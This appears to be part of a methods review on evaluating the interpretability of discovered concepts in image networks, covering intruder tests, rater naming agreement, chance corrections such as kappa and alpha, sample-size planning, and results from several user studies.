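As in an intruder test, the difficulty depends heavily on the wrong answer. If the other image shows a teapot, the description "dog" works as well as "terrier". When Laina and colleagues took the other image from the most similar group, accuracy with ten examples fell to between 55% and 75%, partly because many of the 3,000 groups were near duplicates. The researchers also wrote a program to produce descriptions. It gave 21 different SeLa groups the caption "dogs playing in the grass", which may be true of all of them but can't be used to tell them apart.

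### Level of generality

Suppose the examples of a concept are patches of a terrier's coat. One rater writes "dog", another writes "fur" and a third writes "terrier". All three are right, but the modal share is only 1/3, and merging synonyms doesn't help because none of them are synonyms. If the researcher counts "terrier" as a kind of "dog", the share rises to 2/3, but the count no longer shows whether the raters think the concept includes poodles.

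The three names fit the patches equally well, so more examples of the same kind would not show which one is right. The names differ only in which other images they cover, since "dog" includes a poodle and "fur" also includes a cat. To choose between the names, the researcher would have to measure how strongly poodles and cats activate the concept, or include them among the images that raters sort.

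Researchers have tried to control how general the names are. Zhou and colleagues had workers assign each name to one of six groups, which at least shows when one person has named a texture and another an object. Bau and colleagues removed 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", from their labels. Laina and colleagues give "organism" as an example of a description that may be accurate but applies to too many groups.

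Limiting raters to one word, as in the 2019 experiment, pushes them towards general names. In one word, most people would call each of ACE's three ocean concepts (wavy, calm and shiny) "ocean" or "water". Each concept could then have a very high modal-name share, even though the name does not distinguish it from the other two.

### Raters who see no pattern

Raters who see nothing in common among the examples need a way to say so, or they will write down whatever is in the first image. Participants in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* named each concept in one or two words and wrote "no pattern" if they could not. In *CFM* (2026), a study of a vision model with named concepts, raters could answer "NA".

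Answers of "no pattern" complicate the scoring. Suppose that 12 of 30 raters write "wheel", 13 write "no pattern" and five write other things. "No pattern" is the most frequent answer, but its 43% share does not measure agreement on the concept's meaning. The share for "wheel" is 40% of all raters, or 71% if the researcher drops those who saw no pattern. The lower figure is the better measure of shared meaning, because the "no pattern" answers are evidence that the meaning is not shared.

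Some raters may also answer "NA" to finish quickly. *CFM* excluded participants who gave that answer to almost every naming question. This is reasonable if the other participants could name most of the concepts, but a stricter rule would risk removing careful people who answered "NA" honestly when a concept was hard to name.

### Vocabulary and expertise

People and programs can only name a concept with words in their vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found pairs of latents that shared a name but had different images. For example, two latents named "bridges" had images of different types of bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the program assigned these names. When they removed "bridge", it assigned "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively.

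Human raters have similar gaps in their knowledge. Laina and colleagues tested 20 ordinary ImageNet classes, and raters were 99.0% accurate when shown example images but 95.6% accurate when given the class name. One of the names was "admiral", which in ImageNet means a butterfly. Raters who did not know this may have looked for a naval officer.

Raters' expertise also affects how specific their names are. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, agreement was lowest for concepts from dog breeds, because participants disagreed about the type of animal. Dog breeders might have agreed on the breed, and people who know little about dogs might have agreed on "dog", but a mixed group would give both answers. Zhou and colleagues preferred untrained raters because they expected these raters to give less biased names. However, untrained raters may have no suitable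 words for specialised material such as medical scans.

The situation in which people name a concept also matters. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to evaluate a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Participants saw sets of five image snippets that supposedly represented what the system had recognised, and labelled each set with a word or short phrase. Müller had assembled the sets by hand, so she knew what the snippets had in common.

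Participants differed in how much detail they gave, with some writing "person on tracks" and others "person walking on tracks". They also often left out the feature that the people in a set shared. In some sets, all five people were doing the same thing, such as walking, but in different positions relative to the tracks. Only 37% of the labels for these sets mentioned an action, while 87% mentioned a relation to the tracks. In other sets, the people shared only an item such as red clothing, and 42% of the labels mentioned a surface feature. Some participants wrote only "person". Participants had been thinking about danger, which depends much more on where someone is standing than on what they are wearing, and this probably influenced what they mentioned.

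## How are the scores calculated, and when is agreement more than chance?

Raters who see no pattern still find some intruders by chance, and two people who name a concept carelessly will sometimes write the same word. Researchers correct both the intruder score and the naming agreement score for chance with nearly the same formula, and in each case they must assume how people answer when they don't know.

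### Correcting intruder scores for guessing

Suppose a rater recognises the intruder in a share k of the items and picks at random in the rest. If the chance level is c, the expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Paulo and Belrose found 65% of the intruders with five options, so their corrected score is k = (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.56. On this model, they recognised the intruder in 56% of the items and guessed it correctly in another 9%. An accuracy of 50% gives a corrected score of 0.25 with three options and 0.40 with six. For the newspaper topic about property listings, 23% of raters found the intruder among six words, which gives a corrected score of only 0.08.

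The model assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. A rater who can rule out two of five options and guesses among the other three will be right 33% of the time. The correction turns this into 0.17, as if the rater had known the answer to one item in six and guessed among all five options on the rest. Corrected scores are negative when raters do worse than chance, as they did on the "taxis" topic.

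With five options, the chance accuracy c is 20% only if nothing apart from the concept gives the intruder away. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this for a model that predicts protein structure. Each item showed five stretches of protein with some positions marked, and a language model did the judging instead of people. When they marked random positions in the intruder, a simple rule based only on the marks found it 80% of the time, because the marks in the genuine examples were centred. An accuracy of 65% on those items would therefore have been no evidence of coherence. When they copied the intruder's marks from a genuine example, the rule's accuracy fell to 20.4%.

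### Testing a single concept

To find out whether one concept's score could be luck, researchers can calculate how often pure guessing would do as well. With eight raters and six options, the probability that at least m raters guess correctly is

P(X ≥ m) = Σₓ C(8, x) (1/6)ˣ (5/6)⁸⁻ˣ, summed from x = m to 8,

where C(8, x) is the number of ways to choose x raters out of eight. This gives 0.135 for three correct answers and 0.031 for four, so a concept needs four correct answers for a p-value below 0.05. If a researcher tested 50 meaningless concepts, about 1.5 of them would pass (50 × 0.031), and the chance that at least one passed would be 79%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold is then 0.001, and a concept needs six correct answers out of eight.

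A stricter threshold also rejects more meaningful concepts. If people in general find a concept's intruder half the time, at least four of eight raters will answer correctly in 64% of tests, but at least six will in only 14%. Eight answers also give a very rough estimate of accuracy. When four are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 84%.

With many answers per concept, even a slight advantage over guessing becomes significant. Jedryszek and Crook collected 24 to 54 answers for each of 141 latents, using items with five options. Sixty-one latents scored significantly above chance, but only 17 reached 50% accuracy, the level the researchers required before calling a latent interpretable. At the median of 42 answers, 14 correct ones are enough for significance, which is an accuracy of 33%, or 0.17 after correcting for guessing.

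### When raters make the same mistake

The calculation for a single concept assumes that raters who see no pattern guess independently and choose each option equally often. But wrong answers can cluster, as they did on "taxis". Among six unrelated images, one may stand out because it is the only red one or the only one with a face, and many raters will pick it.

In the extreme case, all eight raters choose the image that stands out. In one item out of six, this image is the intruder by chance and the concept scores 100%. In the other items it scores zero. The average accuracy is still 1/6, so the correction for guessing remains right on average over many concepts. But a meaningless concept passes 17% of the time instead of 3%. About eight out of 50 meaningless concepts would pass, all with perfect scores, and the Bonferroni correction would not remove any of them.

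Researchers can reduce this problem by preparing several items per concept, with different examples and a different intruder in each, so that the intruder is only occasionally the image that stands out. Adding raters to the same item does not solve it. Researchers can also build fake concepts from random examples and count how many pass. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* did something similar in a separate task, where people rated how closely a topic's words were related. It mixed in 16 artificial topics of unrelated words, which helped calibrate the ratings and identify careless raters.

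Raters may also favour certain positions. The language model that Jedryszek and Crook used as a judge found the intruder 28% of the time when it was listed first and 40% of the time when it was listed last. Because the researchers had shuffled the options, this difference added noise to the scores without favouring any particular latent.

### From the tested concepts to the rest

Ghorbani and colleagues reported an intruder score of 14.9 ± 0.3 out of 15. The ±0.3 appears to be the standard deviation between participants, since three people with one mistake each and 27 with none would produce exactly this value. It doesn't measure how much accuracy varied between concepts. All three mistakes could have been on one concept, which 90% of participants would then have answered correctly, or on three different concepts, each answered correctly by 97%.

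With more participants, the researchers would have measured these 15 concepts more precisely, but they would have learned nothing about the concepts they did not test. Suppose a share q of all concepts would fail. The probability that 15 randomly sampled concepts all pass is (1 − q)¹⁵, which is about 5% when q is 18%. So if all 15 pass, up to 18% of all concepts could still fail, at the 95% confidence level. ACE returned at most 2,500 candidates in this study, so 18% would be up to 450 concepts.

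To lower this bound to 5%, a researcher must test 59 concepts without a failure, and to lower it to 1%, 299 concepts. One failure among 15 concepts raises the bound from 18% to 28%. These figures apply only to random samples. If researchers test the concepts that matter most for each class, they can draw conclusions about important concepts but not about the rest.

The same distinction affects the uncertainty of an average score. If R raters judge each of K sampled concepts, the standard error of the average accuracy is approximately

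SE = √(σ²/K + s²/(KR)),

where σ² is the variance in accuracy between concepts and s² is the average variance of the answers within a concept. Extra raters reduce only the second term. Suppose the average accuracy is 70% and the standard deviation between concepts is 25 percentage points. With 15 concepts and eight raters, the standard error is 7.3 points. With 30 raters it is 6.7 points, hardly any better. If the researcher instead spends about the same 450 answers on 56 concepts with eight raters each, it falls to 3.8 points.

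Researchers often estimate such uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own data and recalculating the result. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* resampled the raters' answers, because averages over raters hide how much people differ and make the results look too certain. Jedryszek and Crook resampled latents. Resampling answers estimates how much the result would change with other raters, while resampling latents estimates how much it would change with other latents. Researchers need both estimates to make a general claim about a discovery method.

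### Repeated answers and sample size

When 30 raters each answer 15 items, their 450 answers are not independent. Many raters will miss the intruder if a concept is confusing, and a careless rater will do badly on most concepts. In this example, treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 6.7. The 450 answers provide about as much information as 47 independent ones.

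A mixed-effects logistic regression takes this repetition into account. For two discovery methods, the model is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁mⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that rater i finds the intruder in concept j, and mⱼ is 1 if the concept comes from the second method and 0 if it comes from the first. The term uᵢ describes how good the rater is and vⱼ how easy the concept is. Both vary randomly around zero, and the model estimates how widely. β₁ is the difference between the methods. Its standard error depends on how many concepts and raters there were, so a researcher can't make a result look certain by collecting thousands of answers about a few concepts. If each concept has several items, they need a random term too. The basic model also allows accuracy to fall to zero, which guessing prevents. Researchers can fix this by replacing pᵢⱼ on the left-hand side with the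 corrected value (pᵢⱼ − c) / (1 − c).

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* used simulations to decide how many raters to recruit. The simulations compared two topic models with 50 topics each, one of which had four fewer coherent topics. Simulated raters found the intruder 85% of the time in coherent topics and 1/6 of the time in the others. The goal was to detect the difference between the models in at least 90% of studies, at a significance level of 5%. The appendix gives 25 raters per topic as the number required for intruder tests, but the main text gives a minimum of 15. Chang and colleagues used eight raters, which is too few by either standard. A rough calculation with the same assumptions suggests that a study with eight raters would detect the difference about 45% of the time.

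In this simulation, the raters judged every topic in both models, so the results did not depend on which topics were sampled. A sparse autoencoder may have many thousands of latents, so researchers can test only a sample and must also decide how many concepts to include. The table shows how many they would need from each of two methods to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy in 80% of studies, at a significance level of 5%. As before, it assumes an average accuracy of about 70% and a standard deviation of 25 points between concepts.

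| Raters per concept | Concepts per method | Answers per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 330 |
| 3 | 176 | 528 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 106 | 3,180 |

Using one rater per concept requires the fewest answers, because an answer about a new concept adds more information than another answer about one already rated. However, the researcher then can't tell whether a particular concept failed or just got a wrong answer by chance. Many answers per concept, spread over several items, are better for judging individual concepts. The table also doesn't account for differences in skill between raters. If the same two people judge everything, the result may not hold for other raters, however many concepts the two judge.

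### Measuring agreement on names

In the naming example from Ghorbani and colleagues, 19 of the 30 answers were "person" or "human" and eight were "face" or "head", so the modal-name share was 63%. The following calculations treat the other three answers as all different.

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen raters gave the same name. If nₖ raters out of n gave name k, it is

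A = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Here A = (19 × 18 + 8 × 7) / (30 × 29) = 46%. This is lower than the modal-name share because both raters have to give the same answer, and 11 of the 30 gave something other than the most common name.

Pairwise agreement also depends on the less common names, which the modal-name share ignores. Suppose 15 of 30 raters write "wheel". If the other 15 all write "tyre", the modal-name share is 50% and pairwise agreement is 48%. If they write 15 different words, the share is still 50%, but pairwise agreement is 24%. Small groups also inflate the modal-name share, since two raters who disagree completely still have a share of 50%.

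### Merging synonyms

Counting "face" and "person" as one name raises the modal-name share to 90% and pairwise agreement from 46% to 81%. Because this choice affects the result so much, it should be made before the researchers see which version looks better. They can write down the rule in advance, or let someone who does not know which method produced each concept decide which names to merge.

Merging plurals and spelling variants is rarely controversial. For synonyms, a dictionary is a reasonable guide. By that standard, "human" and "person" can be merged, but "face" and "person" cannot, because a face is part of a person. If researchers also merge names that differ in generality, such as "terrier" and "dog", it is best to report the resulting score alongside the stricter one.

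Merging names in pairs can also group names that mean different things. "Bike" can mean "bicycle" or "motorbike", so a program that merges every pair of synonyms will put all three names in one group. The examples may show which one a rater meant. If they don't, the researcher can leave "bike" as a separate name. Publishing the original answers lets readers check these decisions and try a different rule.

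### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose all 15 concepts in a study come from a network that recognises dog breeds. For each concept, 27 of the 30 raters write "dog" and three write "animal". Pairwise agreement is 81% for every concept, but the names don't distinguish one concept from another. Raters would have agreed just as often if the researchers had shuffled the names among the concepts.

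Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected after such a shuffle:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ), with P̄ₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ².

P̄ is the pairwise agreement averaged over all concepts, and pⱼ is the share of all answers in the study that are name j. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, with agreement in place of accuracy. In the dog example, P̄ₑ = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.82) / 0.18, which is about −0.03 when calculated with the unrounded agreement.

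If each of the 15 concepts had its own set of names, the same raw agreement would lead to a very different kappa:

| Answers for each of 15 concepts | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 give one name, 8 another, 3 all differ; new names for each concept | 46% | 3% | 0.44 |
| 27 give one name, 3 all differ; new names for each concept | 81% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 27 write "dog", 3 write "animal"; same names for every concept | 81% | 82% | −0.03 |

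Researchers can't use kappa to evaluate a single concept, because the expected agreement comes from the answers to all the concepts. With only one concept, there are no answers from other concepts to shuffle. Kappa is then undefined if the raters agree perfectly and close to zero otherwise.

Krippendorff's alpha makes the same comparison in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two answers about the same concept, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn from the whole study. For names that either match or don't, alpha is almost identical to kappa, and the two agree to two decimal places in all three rows of the table. Alpha is more flexible, because Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of raters for every concept and no missing answers (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).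 That review of methods for radiologists recommends alpha if answers are missing. For kappa, it recommends bootstrapped confidence intervals, using a script from *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016).

Researchers can treat each "no pattern" answer as a unique name, so that it stays in either calculation but never counts as agreement.

Kappa can be near zero even when raters are not answering at random. In the dog example, they probably recognised the dogs without difficulty. In practice, kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of language models as judges, human annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, which implies that pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time. Gwet's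 AC1, another coefficient, was 0.846 for the same answers. With two possible answers, AC1 sets the agreement expected by chance at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "yes" answers. This gives 21%, whereas kappa's formula gives 79%.

AC1 would be 0.77 for the dog concepts. This value would be useful for judging whether people agree on what they see, but kappa is better for judging whether the names distinguish the concepts. Reporting raw agreement alongside the corrected value makes it easier to see why the two coefficients differ.

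Ratings can have the same problem when they vary little. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of machine-written justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.043, even though 92% of the pairs of scores differed by at most one point. Since nearly all the justifications had similar scores, two scores for the same justification were no closer than two scores for different ones. Alpha could be low for the same reason in meaning tests where raters score how well a name fits, if almost all the names are good.

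### How much agreement is enough?

By convention, an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong claims (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, 2026). These thresholds are hard to reach when raters name the concepts. If there were 15 concepts with no names in common, and the answers for each were split 19, eight and three, alpha would be 0.44, too low even for a tentative conclusion. Counting "face" and "person" as the same name, and making similar merges for the other concepts, would raise it to 0.80.

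*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) used similar thresholds. Four bird experts ranked different explanations of an image classifier by usefulness. Alpha was 0.70 for explanations involving sparrows, 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 for both together. The researchers took these values as a sign that the ratings were not due to chance, but the thresholds are only for judging whether agreement is high enough to rely on. To show that agreement exceeds chance, a researcher needs a confidence interval for alpha that excludes zero, and a value as low as 0.18 from four raters and 32 items could easily fail that test.

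The exact thresholds are not derived from a calculation. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for classroom research, calls the standard for a good kappa "fairly arbitrary" because high values are harder to achieve with some data than with others. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, cites a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with benchmarks based on replication. For discovered concepts, a natural benchmark would be the agreement that similar raters reach on human-labelled concepts. If they reach an alpha of only 0.50 on those, 0.45 for an algorithm's concepts is a good result.

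The required level also depends on whether researchers use individual answers or combine them. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grades was 0.571, below the conventional minimum, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802. The most common name from a large group can also be stable. If the shares of 19, eight and three out of 30 reflect how people generally answer, "person" would almost always be the most common name in a new group of 30, even though two members picked at random would agree less than half the time.

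### Partial credit for similar names

Krippendorff's alpha can give the kind of partial credit the 2019 reviewer suggested if the researcher defines a distance between each pair of answers, from 0 for identical names to 1 for unrelated ones. Dₒ and Dₑ are then average distances.

With a distance of 0.5 between "face" and "person", the average disagreement in the example falls from 54% to 37%. If all 15 concepts had the same pattern, each with its own names, alpha would rise from 0.44 to 0.62, roughly halfway to the 0.80 a full merge gives. This makes the decision less drastic, but the researcher still has to justify choosing 0.5.

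Distances can also come from a dictionary's hierarchy of meanings or from a language model's word vectors. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns that a poor distance function can create disagreement that is hard to separate from disagreement caused by an ambiguous task. A poor function can also hide disagreement. Word vectors often place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together because people use them in similar sentences, so two raters who gave a concept opposite names would receive credit for nearly agreeing. Researchers can test a distance function before using it by asking people to judge a sample of name pairs and checking whether the pairs they consider close also have small distances.

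## What have the tests found in image networks?

Intruder scores for image networks vary widely. Lay raters found 61% of the intruders in one 2023 experiment, and a small group found all the intruders in another. Both research teams concluded that their concepts were coherent. Much of the difference in scores probably came from how the teams chose the intruders. Scores are easier to interpret when the same raters judge several discovery methods in one study, although the test items can still favour one method.

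### Intruders from the same class

The 61% score is for CRAFT, the factorisation method that found an engine, a blade and jeans in photographs of chain saws. Fel and colleagues showed raters five crops per item, including one intruder from another concept of the same class.

The tests of CRAFT were mainly meant to check one step of the method. In the last layers of a classifier, images of the same class have increasingly similar activations, so concepts that were separate in earlier layers can merge. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest values for it and repeats the factorisation on their activations from an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, which should be more coherent than the original.

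Seventy-three volunteers each answered 15 items with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. Thirty-six worked in machine learning and had responded to an announcement at the researchers' own laboratory or company, and the other 37 had no expertise in the field. The experts found 70.2% of the intruders in concepts and 74.8% in sub-concepts, while the lay raters found 61.1% and 67.0%. After correction for guessing, the experts' scores are 0.63 and 0.69, and the lay raters' are 0.51 and 0.59. This means that lay raters recognised the intruder, rather than guessing it, in only about half of the items with whole concepts.

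Raters can miss the intruder even when a concept is coherent, so this result doesn't mean that half of CRAFT's concepts are incoherent. Concepts of the same class can be hard to tell apart, and one crop can show two of them. For example, a square crop of a chain saw may show part of the engine next to the blade, and the factorisation can give it a high value for both concepts. If this crop is the intruder among four crops of the engine, a careful rater has good reason to think that it belongs.

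In a further experiment, the same participants saw one crop and two groups of images, one for a concept and one for a sub-concept of it. The crop belonged to both groups, and participants chose the group that suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and lay raters 75.0%, compared with 50% if they had no preference. Fel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sub-concepts are more coherent. However, a narrower group will usually suit one of its own members better, even if the wider group is also coherent. For example, a terrier's ear goes better with other terrier ears than with dogs' heads in general, but most people would easily see what the heads have in common.

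### Comparing experts with lay raters

The improvement from concepts to sub-concepts was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold among the lay raters (p = 0.043) but not among the experts (p = 0.18). This difference in significance does not show that sub-concepts help lay people more than experts.

The experts improved by 4.6 percentage points and the lay raters by 5.9. To find out whether the groups differ, a researcher has to test the difference between these improvements, which is only 1.3 points. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 3.5 points for the experts' improvement and 2.9 for the lay raters'. The standard error of the difference is then

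√(3.5² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.5 points,

and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +10 points. The p-value for a difference between the groups is about 0.77. The data are compatible with sub-concepts helping both groups equally, and also with a sizeable advantage for either group.

A weighted average of the two improvements is 5.4 points (p ≈ 0.02). This is better evidence that sub-concepts help than either result alone, but the p-value only accounts for differences between raters' answers. The choice of concepts adds further uncertainty, and Fel and colleagues do not state how many they used. If they used 15 concepts and 15 unrelated sub-concepts, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, the choice of concepts alone would give the improvement a standard error of about 9 points (25 × √(2/15)). The error would be smaller if each sub-concept came from one of the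 tested concepts, because the two would probably be somewhat similar in difficulty.

The groups differed more clearly in overall accuracy. Experts scored nine points higher than lay raters on whole concepts, although both groups had the same task. A study that recruits only colleagues may therefore get a higher score than one that recruits the public, even if the concepts are equally good.

### Easier intruders

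The perfect score comes from O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They studied neurons that activate for several unrelated things. For each neuron, they collected the 100 images that activated it most and clustered them by the activations of the whole layer. They treated each cluster's average activation vector as a concept. One neuron's images separated into apples and sports scenes, and another's into peacocks and vans.

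Eight participants, three of them experts, answered four intruder items and made no mistakes. The researchers reduced the risk of selecting only good examples by using concepts from the first eight neurons and choosing the images at random. But because only four concepts were tested, up to 53% of all concepts could still fail, at the 95% confidence level. The corresponding limit for the 15 concepts tested in 2019 was 18%.

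The intruder in each item came from another concept with the same starting point, usually the same neuron. These items were probably much easier than ones that take the intruder from another concept of the same class. CRAFT's concepts for one class come from the same photographs and often share colours and settings, while two concepts from one neuron come from different photographs, and the clustering separates them only if their activations differ enough. For example, a van is easy to find among peacocks. A lower threshold for separating clusters also split one neuron's images into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, which would make a harder item.

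*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, by members of the same team, tested a related method that starts from the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, instead of from neurons. For the class "police van", one such direction had high activations for both vehicle parts and dogs, and clustering separated the two.

Thirty participants each answered ten items. Each item had four images from one concept and an intruder from another, and the researchers left visible only the regions where the concept had its highest activations. Participants found 88% of the intruders, a score of 0.85 after correction for guessing. The items covered ten classes, so the intruder probably came from a photograph of a different kind of object. This would make it easier to find than CRAFT's intruders, even with most of the image hidden.

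### Several methods in one study

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* compares the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), which the paper introduces, with an earlier model called BotCL. Both are image classifiers that learn their own concepts during training. Seventy-two participants each answered 18 questions, nine about each model.

The questions covered three tasks. In the intruder task, participants saw five images and could answer "None". In the completion task, they saw four images from a concept and had to choose another image that belonged with them. The wrong options came from other concepts of the same model. In the third task, participants named a concept.

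Participants did better with LCBM's concepts, by up to 25% in the intruder task and up to 64% in the completion task, presumably in percentage points. The average gains may be much smaller. If the researchers divided the 18 questions evenly, each model had only three per task. The images came from several datasets, including one of handwritten digits in which each LCBM concept was a single digit. If everyone answered the same questions, the largest gains could depend on one or two unusually easy or difficult items.

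The models also differed in accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LCBM classified 58% of images correctly using 30 concepts, while the better of two BotCL versions classified 34% correctly. A network that has learned less about the images may also have less coherent concepts. The user study therefore compares two particular trained models, and BotCL might have done better on datasets that suited it.

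*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for explaining trained networks: ACE, MCD, and the paper's own method, HU-MCD, which extends MCD. HU-MCD cuts photographs into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on outlines that people had approved or drawn, and then groups segments with similar activations. MCD instead groups positions in the network's grid of activations, so its concepts often appear as blocky regions.

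Raters did a matching task instead of an intruder test. They saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to, with each concept shown as a group of example images. The researchers analysed answers from 41 people, who each completed five items per method. Accuracy was 70.2% for HU-MCD, 42.9% for ACE and 31.2% for MCD, compared with 20% for guessing.

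The researchers excluded people whose accuracy was below 20%, which raises these average scores slightly. They also let participants mark up to three concepts or none. If an answer with three marks earned full credit whenever one was right, a person could score 60% by guessing. The correction for guessing is therefore only approximate, but the same rules applied to all three methods.

HU-MCD's advantage may come partly from how it divides images. Its segments follow the outlines of objects because its segmentation program was trained on human judgements. ACE's segments are often fragments without a clear outline, and people may find them hard to recognise even when the network groups them sensibly. The score measures how well people understand the concepts as each method presents them, so it is weaker evidence about whether HU-MCD's groups are more coherent.

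*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task to compare CRAFT with the researchers' own method, ABC. ABC selects patches where the network has high activations, rather than cutting crops at random positions, and then factorises them much as CRAFT does. Raters saw one image and chose which of three groups of five images represented the same concept. Each method had 20 questions, and the researchers analysed answers from 216 people. The average score was 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT.

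Raters received half a point if they chose two groups and one was correct. This rule leaves the chance level at ⅓, because someone who picks two of the three groups at random includes the correct one two-thirds of the time and scores ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ on average, the same as someone who picks one group at random. After correction for guessing, the scores are 0.92 for ABC and 0.54 for CRAFT.

The reported spread was 28.4 points for CRAFT and 8.7 for ABC. It's unclear whether these figures describe variation between people or between questions. If they describe the 20 questions, the difference of 25.6 points has a standard error of 6.6 and would still be highly significant.

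ABC has an advantage in this task because it removes concepts that would make difficult questions. It discards a concept if the average similarity of its patches' activations is below 0.5, and it merges concepts whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.85. For the class "volcano", it discarded one group with no obvious theme and merged two groups that both showed clouds and smoke. CRAFT kept its default of ten concepts per class, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest that overlap between them may have lowered its score.

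Filtering is a legitimate part of a method, since the method's users will see only the concepts that remain. But to find out whether selecting patches by activation also helps, the researchers would have to apply the same filter to CRAFT. They would also have to check what the filter removes, because a method could score close to 100% by returning only two or three obvious concepts per class and omitting everything else the network uses.

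Expertise in machine learning made almost no difference in this study. On CRAFT's concepts, experts scored 69.4% and others 69.3%. The experts' nine-point advantage in the 2023 experiment may therefore have been due less to their knowledge of machine learning than to who volunteered. Many of the participants in 2026 were university students, including those without expertise, so the two groups may have been more alike than in 2023.

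### Do people give the concepts the same names?

Grobrügge and colleagues also asked participants to say which of the five concepts in each question they recognised, and to describe those in one or two words. Participants recognised 67.1% of HU-MCD's concepts, 50.3% of MCD's and 45.7% of ACE's. MCD did slightly better than ACE, although participants had matched MCD's concepts less accurately than ACE's.

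People's descriptions of the concepts help explain why. The researchers converted each description into a word vector and calculated the cosine similarity between descriptions from different people. For HU-MCD, the average similarity was 0.49 when the descriptions were of the same concept and 0.28 when they were of different concepts from the same class. The corresponding averages were 0.41 and 0.38 for MCD, and 0.39 and 0.29 for ACE. With MCD, people described different concepts from the same class in almost as similar terms as they described a single concept.

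We can correct these figures in the same way as agreement on names, using the similarity between different concepts as the baseline. This gives HU-MCD a score of (0.49 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.29, compared with 0.14 for ACE and 0.05 for MCD. The baseline is high because concepts of one class tend to have related names, so these scores should not be judged by the usual thresholds for alpha. However, participants described only the concepts they recognised, so the scores leave out the concepts that people found most confusing, including more than half of ACE's.

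When the researchers counted a concept as recognisable only if the participant gave it a different name from the others in the question, MCD's share fell from 50.3% to 38.4%, HU-MCD's from 67.1% to 61.0%, and ACE's from 45.7% to 37.8%. Participants evidently found many of MCD's concepts meaningful, but seemed to interpret several of them as the same thing.

The study of LCBM used a similar measure, based on a program that converts short texts into vectors. The similarity between the names participants gave to the same concept was up to 0.35 higher for LCBM than for BotCL. The paper does not compare names across different concepts, so part of this gain could come from general names such as "animal", which would fit LCBM's concepts for both large mammals and close-ups of small animals.

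The two small studies from 2023 instead measured how often people accepted a name they were given. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors*, acceptance was above 91% on every question. O'Mahony and colleagues reported that eight participants agreed with the labels for four sets of images 97% of the time, which corresponds to 31 of 32 judgements. The one person who disagreed was an expert who wanted to replace "curvy" with "sinusoidal".

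### Rating a thousand latents

*CFM* covers many more concepts than any of these studies. It introduces a vision model based on CLIP, with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations for small patches of an image, which makes it possible to show where in the image a latent is active. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated about 1,000 latents from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent"), with five workers for each latent. The researchers conclude that the concepts are highly consistent.

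Workers also rated the relationships between concepts. The researchers call concept u a parent of concept v if u is usually active wherever v is. They calculate

Cᵤᵥ = (total activation of v on patches where both are active) / (total activation of v on all patches where v is active),

and accept the relationship if the result exceeds a threshold. For example, "turtle" could be the parent of "turtle shell". Calculating this for patches instead of whole images prevents "field" from becoming the parent of "cow" merely because the two often occur in the same photograph. Workers rated these relationships from 1 ("not at all related") to 5 ("fully related"), and the researchers consider them accurate too.

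A sample of 1,000 latents is large enough to give a precise average. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across latents on a 100-point scale, the choice of latents would add a standard error of only 0.8 points. But five ratings are too few to judge any single latent reliably.

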